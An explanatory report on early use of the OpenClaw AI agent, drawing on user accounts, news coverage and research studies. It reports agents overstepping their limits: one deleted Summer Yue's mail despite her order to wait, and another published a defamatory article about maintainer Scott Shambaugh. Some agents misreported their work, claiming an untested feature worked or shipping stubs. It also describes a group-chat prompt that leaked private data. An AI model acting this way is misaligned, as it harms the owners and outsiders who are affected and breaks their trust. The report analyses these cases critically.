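Robinson asked in his headline whether other people should set up OpenClaw, and answered "Probably not", unless they were technical and loved spending hours on automation. He considered connecting his home cameras but decided against giving the agent full access. Because he also kept it out of his own mail and accounts, it could not tidy his inbox, though it could order snacks.

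### Programming and looking after computers

Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026) describes how a researcher at the company, which hosts AI models, gave an agent a whole computer. The researcher used a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer for running AI, to avoid risking a work laptop. The agent was meant to help with research on AI for a robot called Reachy Mini, and its first task was to set itself up.

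The agent searched forums for a way to make PyTorch, a common AI programming library, work with the Jetson's graphics chip. It worked out that the built-in storage was too small and sent the researcher a shopping list of drives. Two days later the researcher plugged in a new drive, and the agent found it and set it to load at every startup. But the operating system also needed an upgrade, and the agent could only explain the procedure. The researcher had to do the upgrade by hand, which meant finding an old laptop, looking up commands and struggling with the installation tools.

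The agent did better with voice messages. It had been sending recordings to OpenAI's paid service. To save money, the researcher asked whether it could use Parakeet, a speech model that can run locally. The agent wrote a small transcription program, tested it and switched over. Every later voice message also tested the program, since the researcher would notice if the agent misunderstood.

It also failed in ways that AutoGPT's users would have recognized. While fixing a script, it kept repeating itself until the researcher told it to take notes on what it had already tried. It saved that advice as a rule and followed it "for the most part". When it ran on Codex instead of Claude, it kept asking for permission to do things the researcher had just requested, and once it stopped answering.

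The researcher concluded that OpenClaw made the machine "feel like a new kind of computer". But the post gives no results from the robot research, and most of the work it describes went into the agent's own hardware, software and habits.

Julio let the agent run commands on his server and used it to move his blog. In *Pair Programming with a Lobster*, he compares the agent to a junior developer "who types really fast but sometimes breaks things." Anyone who reads the post can see that the blog works, which is better evidence than most users could offer, but not how much Julio had to repair.

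The agent also let people supervise programming while they did something else. Scientific American reporter Deni Ellis Béchard told an agent called Cy to keep a coding project running and send audio updates. Béchard listened to them while cooking and replied by voice. The article does not cover how the project turned out or how accurately Cy transcribed the voice memos. Béchard recommends treating the agent like a new employee, with few permissions and close supervision until it has earned trust.

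### One car, told five times

The most famous errand was A. J. Stuyvenberg's car purchase. *You Could Use AI to Negotiate Your Next Car Purchase*, by Mike Mason, gives the fullest retelling. Stuyvenberg told his agent to research fair prices on Reddit, contact eight to ten nearby dealerships, collect their offers and use them against each other. The agent filled in contact forms on the dealers' websites and, when a dealer answered by email, replied with a competing quote.

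When some dealers tried to call or text, Stuyvenberg and the agent steered them back to email. They had a deal after three days. According to Mason, Stuyvenberg saved over $4,200 and visited a showroom only to sign.

The task suited the agent well because it involved sending repetitive messages over several days without getting tired or flustered by a dealer's deadline, and Stuyvenberg could read the final offer before committing to anything. The saving is harder to judge because Mason does not say what price it was measured against. If it was a discount from the list price, and Stuyvenberg could have got $3,000 off by haggling himself, the agent saved him only the other $1,200 and the effort of haggling.

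A buyer could also have paid CarEdge, a service Mason mentions that has used an AI agent to negotiate with dealers since 2024. It charges $40 to $50 and saves customers $1,500 on average. Stuyvenberg's result looks much better, but it is a single purchase, and fewer people would have repeated the story if he had saved $300. Mason thinks a private agent has an advantage because dealers mistake it for an ordinary customer, which is plausible but can't be tested with one sale.

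By March, a retelling of the story had left out the human's role. OpenClaw Hunt's *AI Car Negotiation Agent* (2026) describes an unnamed developer who saved $4,200 with "zero manual effort". The sum and the method match Stuyvenberg's, so this is almost certainly the same car. But in Mason's version, Stuyvenberg dealt with callers and helped reach the agreement.

The car purchase also appears in Willison's post of January 30, in Reece's quotation from it, and in *Crazy ways people are using OpenClaw*, a list from about the same time. Someone who read all five versions could easily have mistaken one purchase for several. Another item on that list, an agent that worked out how to decode an audio message, sounds like Steinberger's story from Marrakesh.

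Willison cited the car as an example of the value people got from "throwing caution to the wind". In the same post, he called this kind of software his current pick for a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle that NASA launched in 1986 despite engineers' warnings.

### Who had something to sell

The list of crazy uses opens with Bhanu, the founder of SiteGPT, a software service. He announced that he had "10 AI agents working 24x7" to bring it to $1 million in yearly revenue. The $1 million is a goal, and the list includes no sales figure. The announcement also advertised SiteGPT, so it could benefit Bhanu even if the agents did nothing useful.

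Video makers had a similar incentive because their income depends on views. Newton cites a video by Alex Finn titled "Clawdbot is the most powerful AI tool I've ever used in my life". The project chose which users to quote on its website. One praises the memory, the setup and the heartbeat. Another, a beginner, writes "2 am and Im still going". Both were clearly enjoying themselves, but neither mentions a finished task.

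On January 25, Levangie Labs' *Clawdbot Trend Analysis* (2026) used the company's AI to go through 5,620 posts on X and found more than 200 mentions of the software. The posts came from lists of AI enthusiasts and newsmakers kept by the technology commentator Robert Scoble. The analysis is a fair guide to what excited those people, but it cannot show whether the reported tasks worked. It also publicized the company's AI.

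The more careful writers had interests too:

- MacStories later added a note to Viticci's review promoting an OpenClaw guide for members of its club.
- Newton's boyfriend works at Anthropic, which sells a rival agent but also the models that many OpenClaw users pay for.
- Mason advises companies on AI strategy and presents the car as an early sign of what their customers will do.
- Under the Hugging Face post, a commenter advertises a plugin for cutting the cost of running the agent.

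None of this makes their accounts false. Newton discloses the connection in the first lines of his column, and Viticci was already enthusiastic more than two weeks before the guide. A more useful test is whether a stranger could verify the work. Robinson's PDF and Julio's blog pass, and Viticci's Zapier replacement nearly does, because he describes it in enough detail for another user to build the same thing. Accounts that include failures also deserve more trust, and Robinson and the Hugging Face researcher both describe theirs openly.

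Disappointed users probably published fewer accounts, since someone who gives up after an afternoon has little reason to write a long post about it. Newton wrote one because trying new software is part of his job. AFP's *OpenClaw's AI agent does everything, even social media* (2026) reported on February 2 that mistakes and breakdowns had led many people to abandon the software quickly, but it gave no number.

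### Which chores came up more than once

| Task | Who described it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morning briefing or daily report | Viticci, Newton, Robinson, Peguine, Hugging Face | Newton's broke; the others were still using theirs |
| Turning speech into text | Viticci, Béchard, Hugging Face | Worked |
| Programming or looking after a computer | Béchard, Julio, Hugging Face | Julio's blog moved; the Jetson needed manual work; Béchard gives no outcome |
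| Watching a website for news | Viticci, Robinson | Set up in minutes by Viticci, and by chatting in the case of Robinson's son |
| Buying things | Robinson, Stuyvenberg | Worked, with human help |
| Handling invoices | Peguine | Satisfied, by his own account |
| Making a remote control for a television | Viticci | Worked |
| Making an audiobook | A friend of Béchard | In progress when the friend described it |

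The tasks near the top are easy to repeat, and mistakes in them do little harm. A bad briefing wastes a few minutes, and the user can complain and get a better one the next day. Paying an invoice wrongly is more serious, which may be one reason only Peguine mentions invoices.

The table does not include clearing an inbox, the first task promised on the website. Béchard writes that people were using OpenClaw to summarize their mail and check in for flights, and AFP repeats early adopters' claims that it sent emails for them, but neither describes a named user's experience with these tasks. Viticci connected his Gmail account but wrote about other uses. Some people surely did let the agent sort their mail, but mail is private, so they could not publish the results as proof the way Julio could publish a blog.

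Several users also had to look for work to give the agent. Béchard had "no pressing needs for Cy" and called a friend for ideas. The friend, who had his own agent, advised asking Cy for help whenever a task came up. Tech Brew noted a genre of jokes about people who spent a weekend connecting the software and then found their lives too boring to automate.

For many of these early users, finding new things to try was part of the appeal. The commenter in the Clawdbot thread on Hacker News who had spent over $300 in two days called the tasks "fairly basic". The software "click[ed]" for that commenter because the agent could make new skills, run jobs on a schedule and take messages from anywhere. Robinson also kept thinking of new jobs for the agent, such as watching a second-hand marketplace for cheap retro games, even though he had just advised most of his readers not to install it.

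## What did agents do that their owners did not expect?

Robinson's agent bought chips at his request, but other agents did things that nobody had requested. UNU describes the stories about them as ranging "from the delightful to the faintly unsettling". Public records or screenshots support some of these stories, while others rely on one person's account.

### A voice message and a phone call

One of the first surprises was a happy one, when Steinberger's agent answered a voice message from Marrakesh. Clawdbot's *Audio / Voice Notes* (2025), a documentation page dated December 5, 2025, already describes transcription as an optional feature, in which the program downloads the recording, runs a transcription command that the user has chosen and passes the text to the model. Steinberger presumably added this feature after the surprise, which therefore probably came in the project's first two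 weeks.

Steinberger's agent had no instructions for handling recordings, so it used his OpenAI key and sent a recording to OpenAI without asking him about either step. He didn't mind, but a doctor whose agent did the same with dictated notes about a patient would have had a serious privacy problem.

Steinberger also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had watched his agent "happily click the 'I'm not a robot' button", which websites use to keep out automated programs.

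*Agents Unleashed* describes a user who told his agent to build other agents and, within a week, woke to a phone call from it. He claimed that it had registered a phone number by itself, connected the number to a voice service and waited until morning to call and ask "What's up?" Béchard's agent had also phoned, but Béchard had asked it to.

If the story is accurate, the heartbeat or a scheduled task probably triggered the call, and the idea could have come from an earlier conversation. But phone services normally require an account and a payment method, so the user had probably given the agent more access, or a stronger hint, than the story suggests.

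### A dating profile for Jack Luo

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student and startup founder in California, installed OpenClaw as an assistant. He "wanted to explore its capabilities", so he told it to join Moltbook and other platforms. The agent then created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening potential dates, according to an AFP report carried in The Star's *Hot bots* (2026).

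The profile described Luo as someone who would build you a custom AI tool because you mentioned a problem, then "take you on a midnight ride to watch ...". Luo told AFP that he was looking for love, but the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically". He had not found a match through it.

Luo's broad instruction explains this case well, since "other platforms" literally includes a dating site and MoltMatch was one of the few other sites built for agents at the time. A friend given the same instruction would probably have guessed that Luo meant forums, or would have asked. The agent finished without asking Luo or telling him. The result also involved other people, because anyone who matched with Luo would have been getting to know someone unaware that he was on the site.

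AFP also looked at the most popular profiles. The third "most wanted" profile, "June Wu", had nine matches and showed the face of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Chong had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. She called the discovery "really shocking" and wanted the profile taken down.

A human was probably responsible for the use of Chong's photos. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought someone had connected an agent to a fake X account that used them, because the site only let agents swipe, match, message and tip. But an agent apparently wrote the text of Luo's profile, so agents may have had more freedom than Chun believed. Still, a person stealing a model's photos is a much more familiar explanation than an agent choosing a stranger's face. Nectar AI, the company that ran this version of the site, did not answer AFP's questions.

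### The article about Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Coding agents were submitting so many poor contributions that the project had made a rule about new code. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes the rule, which required a human in the loop who could show they understood the changes.

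In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, sent matplotlib a pull request meant to make the library slightly faster. A reader of Shambaugh's blog later pointed out that Mary Jane Rathbun was an American zoologist who specialized in crustaceans. The pull request addressed an issue that Shambaugh had written for beginners. He had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than fixing it would have taken, because he wanted a new programmer to learn from it. He closed the request.

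The agent answered with a link to an article on its own blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Willison (2026) reproduced the comment, which ended, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

The article was about 1,100 words long. In his first post about it, a copy of which is on Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh wrote that the agent went through his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, and blamed his decision on ego, insecurity and fear of competition. He wrote that it also presented invented details as fact, and used personal information from elsewhere on the web to argue that he was "better than this".

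The agent later published an apology but left the article online and continued submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh explains in the series of posts *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the maintainers would not have accepted the code from anyone, because they decided the gain in speed was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running the code.

The article persuaded some people anyway. Shambaugh estimated, without counting, that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked to its blog without also linking to his account. He explains, convincingly, that the article was well written and that few readers will check every claim in a quarrel between strangers.

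### What the operator said

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the article appeared. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a simulated computer with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

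The operator used timed reminders to have the agent look for projects, fix bugs, open pull requests and check for replies. The operator had also told it to blog often about its work and record its dealings with people on GitHub. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". After complaints about the article began, the operator wrote only "you should act more professional".

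In the statement, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading the article before publication. Between those two denials, the version on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator almost certainly left out a "not", because the sentence as written contradicts the rest of the statement.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh found it half-hearted. The operator also did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the article appeared.

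The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The file contained an instruction to have strong opinions and the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." Under "The Only Real Rule" were instructions not to be an asshole or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game."

Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. People who want a model to misbehave often need elaborate tricks to get around its training. This file contained no such tricks, and the model played the character that the file described in plain English.

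### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh set out three explanations and gave odds for each.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Main evidence for it | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without direction or approval | 75% | It worked day and night at regular intervals and wrote long posts too quickly for a person | The operator could have sent it a message at any time |
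| The operator ordered or approved the article | 20% | The operator stayed anonymous, waited six days and may have wanted attention | The agent apologized and attacked nobody else |
| A person wrote it, or prompted it in an ordinary chat | 5% | Nobody knew of an earlier attack of this kind by an agent | The account was active for 59 hours without a long break |

The activity record is the best of this evidence because it comes from GitHub, not the operator. The Shamblog reports that the agent worked from Tuesday evening to Friday morning and published the article eight hours after it started. A person is very unlikely to have done all that work by hand, but the operator could still have sent one short message in the seventh hour. The record is therefore much better evidence against the last explanation than against the second.

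The writing style also doesn't show whether the model started the article by itself or at the operator's suggestion. Shambaugh points to the dashes, bold text and short leading questions typical of language models, but a model would have produced them in either case.

Some readers doubted that the agent had acted alone. One thought the article's tone was too different from the rest of the agent's blog and suspected an owner who was playing a character. Shambaugh had argued that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked on their own websites. Another reader replied that nobody would have to ask for an attack, because a request for an emotional response against discrimination could produce much the same text. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might behave this way by itself, but noted that an owner could also easily prompt it.

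It is also unclear who wrote the aggressive lines in SOUL.md. OpenClaw's default version includes an instruction to the agent, "This file is yours to evolve", so the agent could have added them. The operator suggested this in a passage that a commenter quoted on Hacker News, saying they didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had got into the file. They assumed the agent had picked up some changes after they connected it to Moltbook. If so, outside text helped change its character.

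At least part of that explanation is doubtful. The free-speech line is an instruction to support the "1st ammendment", and the opening is "Your a scientific programming God!" People make such spelling mistakes much more often than language models do. The operator also had a reason to prefer the explanation that the file had changed by itself.

Shambaugh's 75 percent estimate that nobody ordered the article seems reasonable, but it makes the event sound more spontaneous than it was. The operator had asked for frequent blog posts about the agent's dealings with people, told it to respond without asking, and left it running with a file containing the instruction not to back down. A post about the refused pull request followed these instructions. The agent added the personal attack itself, but an angry article was a foreseeable risk under those instructions.

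### Instructions that failed

Steinberger had an earlier, milder embarrassment when a tester in a group chat got his agent to post a listing of his home directory. According to Moltbot's lore page, Steinberger replied, "clawd what did we discuss about talking with people xD". The joke suggests that he had already told the agent how to behave around others.

Text from someone other than the owner caused this, though the tester did not hide or disguise it. Kasimir Schulz of the AI security company HiddenLayer uses the "lethal trifecta" test to check whether an AI system can reach private data, communicate with the outside world and receive content from untrusted sources. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes his view that OpenClaw meets all three conditions. All three were present in the group chat.

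Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. She had been testing OpenClaw for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. In February she gave it access to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting mail anyway, though no stranger had misled it.

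Control from a phone was one of OpenClaw's main attractions, but she posted on X that she could not stop the agent from her phone and "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb". She stopped the deletions by shutting down the programs on that machine.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw shortens the earlier part of a session that grows too long, a step known as compaction. Yue said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that her original instruction disappeared in the process, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

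A small test could miss this. Suppose the model can take in 200,000 tokens and an average email uses 500. Fifty test emails would fill an eighth of the space, but 400 real ones would fill it and force the program to shorten the text. Yue's weeks of success showed that the agent obeyed her instruction while the model could still read it.

The loss of the instruction may also explain why the agent went from suggesting deletions to making them. If the shortened text kept the task of finding mail to delete but left out the order to wait, the model would have received something close to a request for deletion. This is a guess, and Yue was unsure about part of the cause. She had removed all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

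Afterwards the agent said it had violated her instruction, told her "You're right to be upset" and saved a rule to get explicit approval. A rule in a file is safer than one in a chat because compaction does not remove it from the file, but the model still has to follow the rule. Permission to read mail but not delete it would have protected the inbox even after the model lost the instruction.

Nobody has established how much Yue lost. Windows Central puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete them despite repeated orders to stop. At a conference in March, a speaker said the agent had deleted "her entire inbox" and overstated Yue's role by calling her head of safety for all of Meta. By then, the post had close to 10 million views and people had exaggerated the story as they retold it.

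While snowed in at home in North Carolina at the end of January, the engineer Chris Boyd used OpenClaw to set up a news digest that arrived by email at 5:30 every morning. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that after he gave the agent access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and sent unwanted messages to other contacts. "I realised it wasn't buggy. It was dangerous," he said.

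Boyd rewrote parts of the code to make his copy safer, but did not publicly identify what caused the messages. Some could have been the pairing codes that OpenClaw sends to unknown senders, who on a personal account could include the owner's acquaintances. Hundreds of messages to the same two people look more like a loop in which each message triggered another. Either fault would lie in the software or its settings and could occur without any decision by the model.

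### "Be resourceful before asking"

OpenClaw encouraged agents to fill gaps in their instructions. According to Shambaugh, its default SOUL.md included the instructions to "have opinions" and "be resourceful before asking". This was sensible advice for a personal assistant. The Hugging Face researcher found it tiresome when an agent kept asking permission for things already requested, and Steinberger's story about the voice message in Marrakesh was worth telling because his agent acted without asking.

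The same advice led Luo's agent to create a dating profile for Luo. In both cases, the agent had a goal, encountered something its owner had not mentioned, and chose how to continue. The model could not reliably predict which choice its owner would like, and owners often didn't know themselves until afterwards.

The harm from a wrong guess depended mainly on what it could affect. Steinberger could have ignored a bad transcript, but Yue could not simply ignore missing mail, and Shambaugh could not take back an article that strangers had already read. It would therefore make sense to let an agent improvise when the result is a draft, and to require approval before it deletes, publishes or writes to other people. Two readers of Shambaugh's blog proposed such controls, built into the software below SOUL.md, though both were promoting their own agent programs.

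Dania Durnas of Aikido Security was more pessimistic. In a passage Shambaugh quotes, Durnas says of OpenClaw, "It's only useful when it's dangerous", and adds that removing its claws only rebuilds ChatGPT. Robinson's agent is a counterexample, since it bought the right wipes even with his restrictions in place. But Durnas has a point about the tasks people found most exciting, since an agent that must ask before every message cannot bargain with car dealers overnight.

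### Who answers for it?

Steinberger put much of the responsibility on users, telling Bloomberg that the main security breaches came from people who had not read the guidelines and that the project was for "tech savvy people that know what they are doing". He also admitted that no setup was perfectly secure. Boyd had called the software half-baked and said Steinberger had released it too early. Steinberger replied that open-source software could not be released too early, because he had built it in public from the start and anyone could take part.

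This defense has some merit. Steinberger gave the program away, described its dangers and told newcomers not to use it yet. But Yue and Boyd were the kind of expert users he said it was for. The project's website also advertised clearing an inbox first among the software's abilities, and that was more or less the job Yue gave it.

The defense is even weaker when an agent harms someone other than its owner. Neither Shambaugh nor Boyd's contacts had installed anything or accepted any risk, and a warning in the documentation couldn't protect them because they had no reason to read it.

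Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, brought up Yue's inbox at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she warned about companies that avoid blame by saying "the algorithm did it". She wanted companies to test agents rigorously and make failures traceable through every step to whoever was responsible.

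Crawford was talking about companies, but the phrase fits Rathbun's operator quite well. "I do not know why MJ Rathbun decided" to publish the article, the operator wrote, and seemed to consider that a sufficient answer. The phrase is harder to apply to the companies that supplied the models. The operator had deliberately spread the work among them, so each saw only part of what the agent was doing.

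It can be difficult to find out why an agent misbehaved. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, told AFP that it might be because of poor design or because its user had told it to. The evidence that would show which is mostly on the user's machine, in the messages, logs and old versions of SOUL.md. Rathbun's operator published a statement and one version of SOUL.md, but nobody else could check whether they were complete.

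Shambaugh wanted laws to make operators liable for their agents, along with ways to identify an agent and trace it to its owner. He contrasted the anonymous operator with the news site Ars Technica, which had covered his case with quotations attributed to him that an AI had made up. Ars Technica withdrew the article, and the reporter apologized and took responsibility. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to lose.

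Rathbun's account joined the argument too, posting a GitHub comment that objected to holding the operator responsible. According to the comment, a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, but an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a line to its instructions. The account also argued that the order to stop arguing with maintainers had come only after the article.

The late order is a reason to blame the operator more, since nobody had set limits beforehand. An operator also has more power over an agent than a boss has over an employee, because the operator can rewrite its character, take away its accounts or turn it off. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. By the time he published the operator's statement, the account was inactive.

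## What do larger studies of users show?

What happened to Summer Yue's inbox became famous because it was unusual, and most people who wrote at length about their first week with OpenClaw were enthusiasts or reviewers. By September 2026, researchers had also collected large numbers of Reddit posts, surveyed users, observed students working with the agent and tested it on simulated errands.

### From a million posts to 44,767

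In the largest of these studies, *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit for posts and comments from January 31 to April 26, 2026 that contained "openclaw", "clawdbot" or "moltbot". They found 1,100,308, of which 96 percent were comments, and they call both "posts".

A language model first picked out the posts whose writers described using OpenClaw or trying to. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then used a single excerpt from each of these posts to label something the writer cared about with one of 21 values, such as privacy or affordability. It judged whether that value was "met" and recorded which part of the software was involved and any consequence the writer mentioned, such as lost time or a large bill.

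| Step | Posts left |
|---|---|
| Mentions the software | 1,100,308 |
| Describes the writer's own experience | 187,479 |
| Involves one of the 21 values | 73,093 |
| Also gives a consequence for the writer | 44,767 |

The second step removed more than 60 percent of the first-person posts. One example in the model's instructions is "I am developing custom skills for clients", which describes real use but expresses no value. The results therefore exclude anyone who uses the software every day but mentions it only in this neutral way.

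Ma and colleagues checked the first step on 50 posts. Human reviewers agreed with nine in ten of the posts the model kept, but the model missed about a fifth of the posts they would have kept. For the second step, six people working in pairs reviewed 400 posts and agreed with the model's choice of value 94 percent of the time. That figure is inflated because they saw the model's answer first and a blank box counted as agreement. The team had also used the same 400 posts to refine its coding rules. The model was less reliable on rare categories, so the results for large groups of posts are more reliable.

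### What "met" means

The model marked a value as met if the excerpt described it as supported or protected, and as not met if the writer described it as harmed or threatened, or asked for something that was missing. The share of posts marked "not met" is not a failure rate, because for usability it includes beginners who don't know where to start and a user who is "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools", even if nothing has gone wrong.

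Overall, the value was met in 54.6 percent of the 73,093 posts. Ma and colleagues sorted the 21 values into six groups:

| Group | What the writer cared about | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | Pursuing their own goals while the agent works | 77.3% |
| Reviewability | Seeing and approving what the agent does | 53.9% |
| Affordable operation | Money and other resources | 47.9% |
| Dependable operation | Whether it works reliably and can be repaired | 46.9% |
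| Bounded reach | What it can access, and who controls that | 44.4% |
| Equitable access | Who can get it working at all | 42.8% |

The lowest rate for any part of the software was 35.3 percent, in 9,483 posts about what a run consumed or cost. A run is the work from the user's instruction to the result.

Some of these differences come from how the model labeled the posts. It gave each post only one value, so it could easily have put "it booked my table" under autonomy and "it failed to book my table" under dependability. Among posts about how well a task went, the value was met in 93.0 percent of autonomy posts but only 53.6 percent of dependability posts. The model also used the label "risk exposure" only when a writer reported or clearly expected harm, which helps explain why the value was met in just 10.7 percent of those posts.

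Looking at all 18,646 posts about how well a task went avoids much of this problem. Of these, 67.7 percent were favorable, about twice as many as were unfavorable.

### Time regained and work left undone

To help interpret the numbers, one researcher on the team read 240 excerpts chosen at random from the most common combinations of value and consequence. The excerpts give a good picture of daily use, but there are too few to show how common each experience was.

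Satisfied users often wrote about no longer having to do a chore, and less about getting a better result. "Giving OpenClaw a pair of hands has freed up my hands!" one wrote. Another had the agent write a script to pay for parking at the times when they used to get tickets.

Complaints about reliability often described runs that ended without doing the work. One agent "never actually transitions from 'planning' to 'doing'", however often its user approved the plan. Another user warned that free models would "quietly ship you a stub and move on", leaving a placeholder where working code should be. If the chosen model returned an empty answer, OpenClaw could switch to a backup model without showing an error. One agent told its user that an untested feature worked. Gary Marcus had expected OpenClaw to share this fault with AutoGPT.

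Hidden failures also reduce the time saved on successful jobs, because the user has to check every job. Suppose a chore takes 30 minutes by hand and checking the agent's work takes 10. If the agent always succeeds, the user saves 20 minutes each time. If it fails one time in three and the user then does the chore by hand, the average saving drops to 10 minutes.

Checking bothered users least when they could do it before or after a run. One user let an agent do email outreach under the rule "nothing sends without a human". Requests during a run were more annoying. One user's Mac mini kept showing permission prompts for things the user had just requested, and another user ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval windows never appeared. In 1,914 posts, the main consequence was the effort of supervising, and the value was met in only 29.4 percent of those posts.

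After a failure, users in the sample tended to try another model or give the agent easier tasks, and rarely wrote that they had given up. This may be because they were patient, or because people who uninstalled the software stopped posting.

### Paying for 48 heartbeats a day

One Reddit user complained of "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day" just to check whether anything was scheduled. Sonnet is one of Anthropic's Claude models, and 48 checks a day is the usual default.

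Even a check that finds nothing can be expensive, because OpenClaw resends the earlier conversation with every request. If each exchange adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth request contains 100,000 tokens. All hundred requests together contain 5,050,000 tokens, about 50 times the length of the conversation.

According to OpenClaw's documentation, a heartbeat with the full history uses about 100,000 tokens, which adds up to 4.8 million a day even if the user types nothing. Running each heartbeat in a fresh session uses only 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, or at most 240,000 a day, but users have to turn that option on.

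Notebookcheck describes a user whose heartbeat sent 120,000 tokens to Claude Opus at each check, costing about $0.75. The user spent $18.75 in one night on about 25 checks, essentially to find out whether it was daytime yet. At that price, 48 checks a day would cost $36. With 5,000 tokens per check, they would cost about $1.50. Some providers charge less for text they have recently processed, so actual bills can be lower.

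The default settings could make this worse. In the January documentation, alerts went to the chat app the user last used, but a later version runs the checks and sends the results to a chat app only if the user chooses one. Someone who didn't know this could pay for 48 checks a day and never get an alert on their phone. OpenClaw also skips the check if the checklist file is empty but runs it if the file is missing.

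Ordinary requests could be expensive too. Another Reddit user reported using 2.88 million tokens in half an hour to play a song on YouTube, change the volume and look up some usage figures. That would cost $18 at the price in Notebookcheck's example.

Heavy users paid far more than a typical subscription costs. The Hugging Face researcher who ran an agent on a Jetson spent over $400 on Claude in one week. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* reports costs of $25 to $50 a day after Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its Claude subscriptions. That would be $750 to $1,500 over 30 days. But the researcher thought a $10-a-month subscription to MiniMax, a cheaper model, could get a user "very far".

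None of these sources gives an average cost, and with such a wide range, an average would be of little use to a newcomer. Reddit users who had their costs under control had usually moved to a more predictable plan, a smaller agent or a model on their own computer. They had to keep adjusting these arrangements, which took up some of the time the agent saved.

### Installation, and posts that may be advertisements

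Equitable access had the lowest rate of the six groups, and 45 percent of its posts were about setup, such as installing the software or connecting accounts. One person who had finished called it "still annoying as hell to setup". Another got it running within a day but would probably have given up halfway without a guide. A third person stopped updating the software because each new version broke something and took hours to fix.

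These difficulties created demand for paid hosting. Powers, in *openclaw hosting comparison*, counts a dozen companies that began offering to run OpenClaw for customers within weeks. On March 11, the developer tobiasbischoff (2026), in *LobsterLair*, offered such a service for $19 a month, saying that maintaining a private installation "ate more time than actually using the agent".

Some of the Reddit posts sound much like that sales pitch. Ma and colleagues illustrate their themes with 24 quotations, two of which recommend a hosting service under the same odd name, "Run Lobster (OpenClaw)". One poster says it cut the time they spend running a small software business from eight hours a week to 45 minutes. The other says they moved to it after three failed attempts to install OpenClaw. In a separate list of examples, a third poster says they switched to managed hosting "and my weekends came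 back". All three may be real customers, but an advertiser posing as a customer would write much the same thing.

Ma and colleagues screened out only some promotion. They instructed the model to drop advertisements and product introductions unless they contained a specific evaluation, but disguised advertisements usually contain one. They describe no filter for bots or for accounts that posted the same message repeatedly. They also left the original text out of the released data, so outsiders cannot use those data to count the posts that name a hosting company.

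Such advertisements could affect both ends of the ranking, since a story about regained hours counts in favor of autonomous operation and one about a failed installation counts against equitable access. But it would take thousands of them to produce the whole gap between 77.3 and 42.8 percent.

### Whose experience is missing

The percentages are shares of posts, so it would be wrong to say that 54.6 percent of users were satisfied. Someone who writes 40 comments while repairing a broken installation counts 40 times as much as a contented user who writes one. Ma and colleagues could not correct for this because they had no stable way to identify who wrote each post.

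The posts also cover only the period after the first surge, so they can't show what drew the first users in January. Ma and colleagues began on January 31 because the software had taken its final name by then, but it already had more than 114,000 GitHub stars. Later users had often seen the news coverage, and may have expected more of the software or been less able to install it.

### Did users plan to continue?

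A March 2026 survey, *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework* (Du, 2026), recruited people who had already used OpenClaw through a survey platform and online communities about AI tools. Of these, 436 gave usable answers. Most were highly educated, just over half were under 30, and 63 percent were students or academics.

Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Intention to continue using the software averaged 3.90, and distrust averaged 2.94, just below the midpoint of 3. Du then used structural equation modeling, which estimates several relationships between survey answers at once. In Du's model, beliefs about the software affect users' attitudes and distrust, which in turn affect their intention to continue.

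| Relationship | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Better than the alternatives → favorable attitude | 0.32 |
| Seems intelligent → favorable attitude | 0.27 |
| Seems personalized → favorable attitude | 0.21 |
| Seems risky → distrust | 0.28 |
| Privacy worries → distrust | 0.24 |
| Hard to understand → distrust | 0.19 |
| Favorable attitude → intention | 0.49 |
| Distrust → intention | −0.22 |

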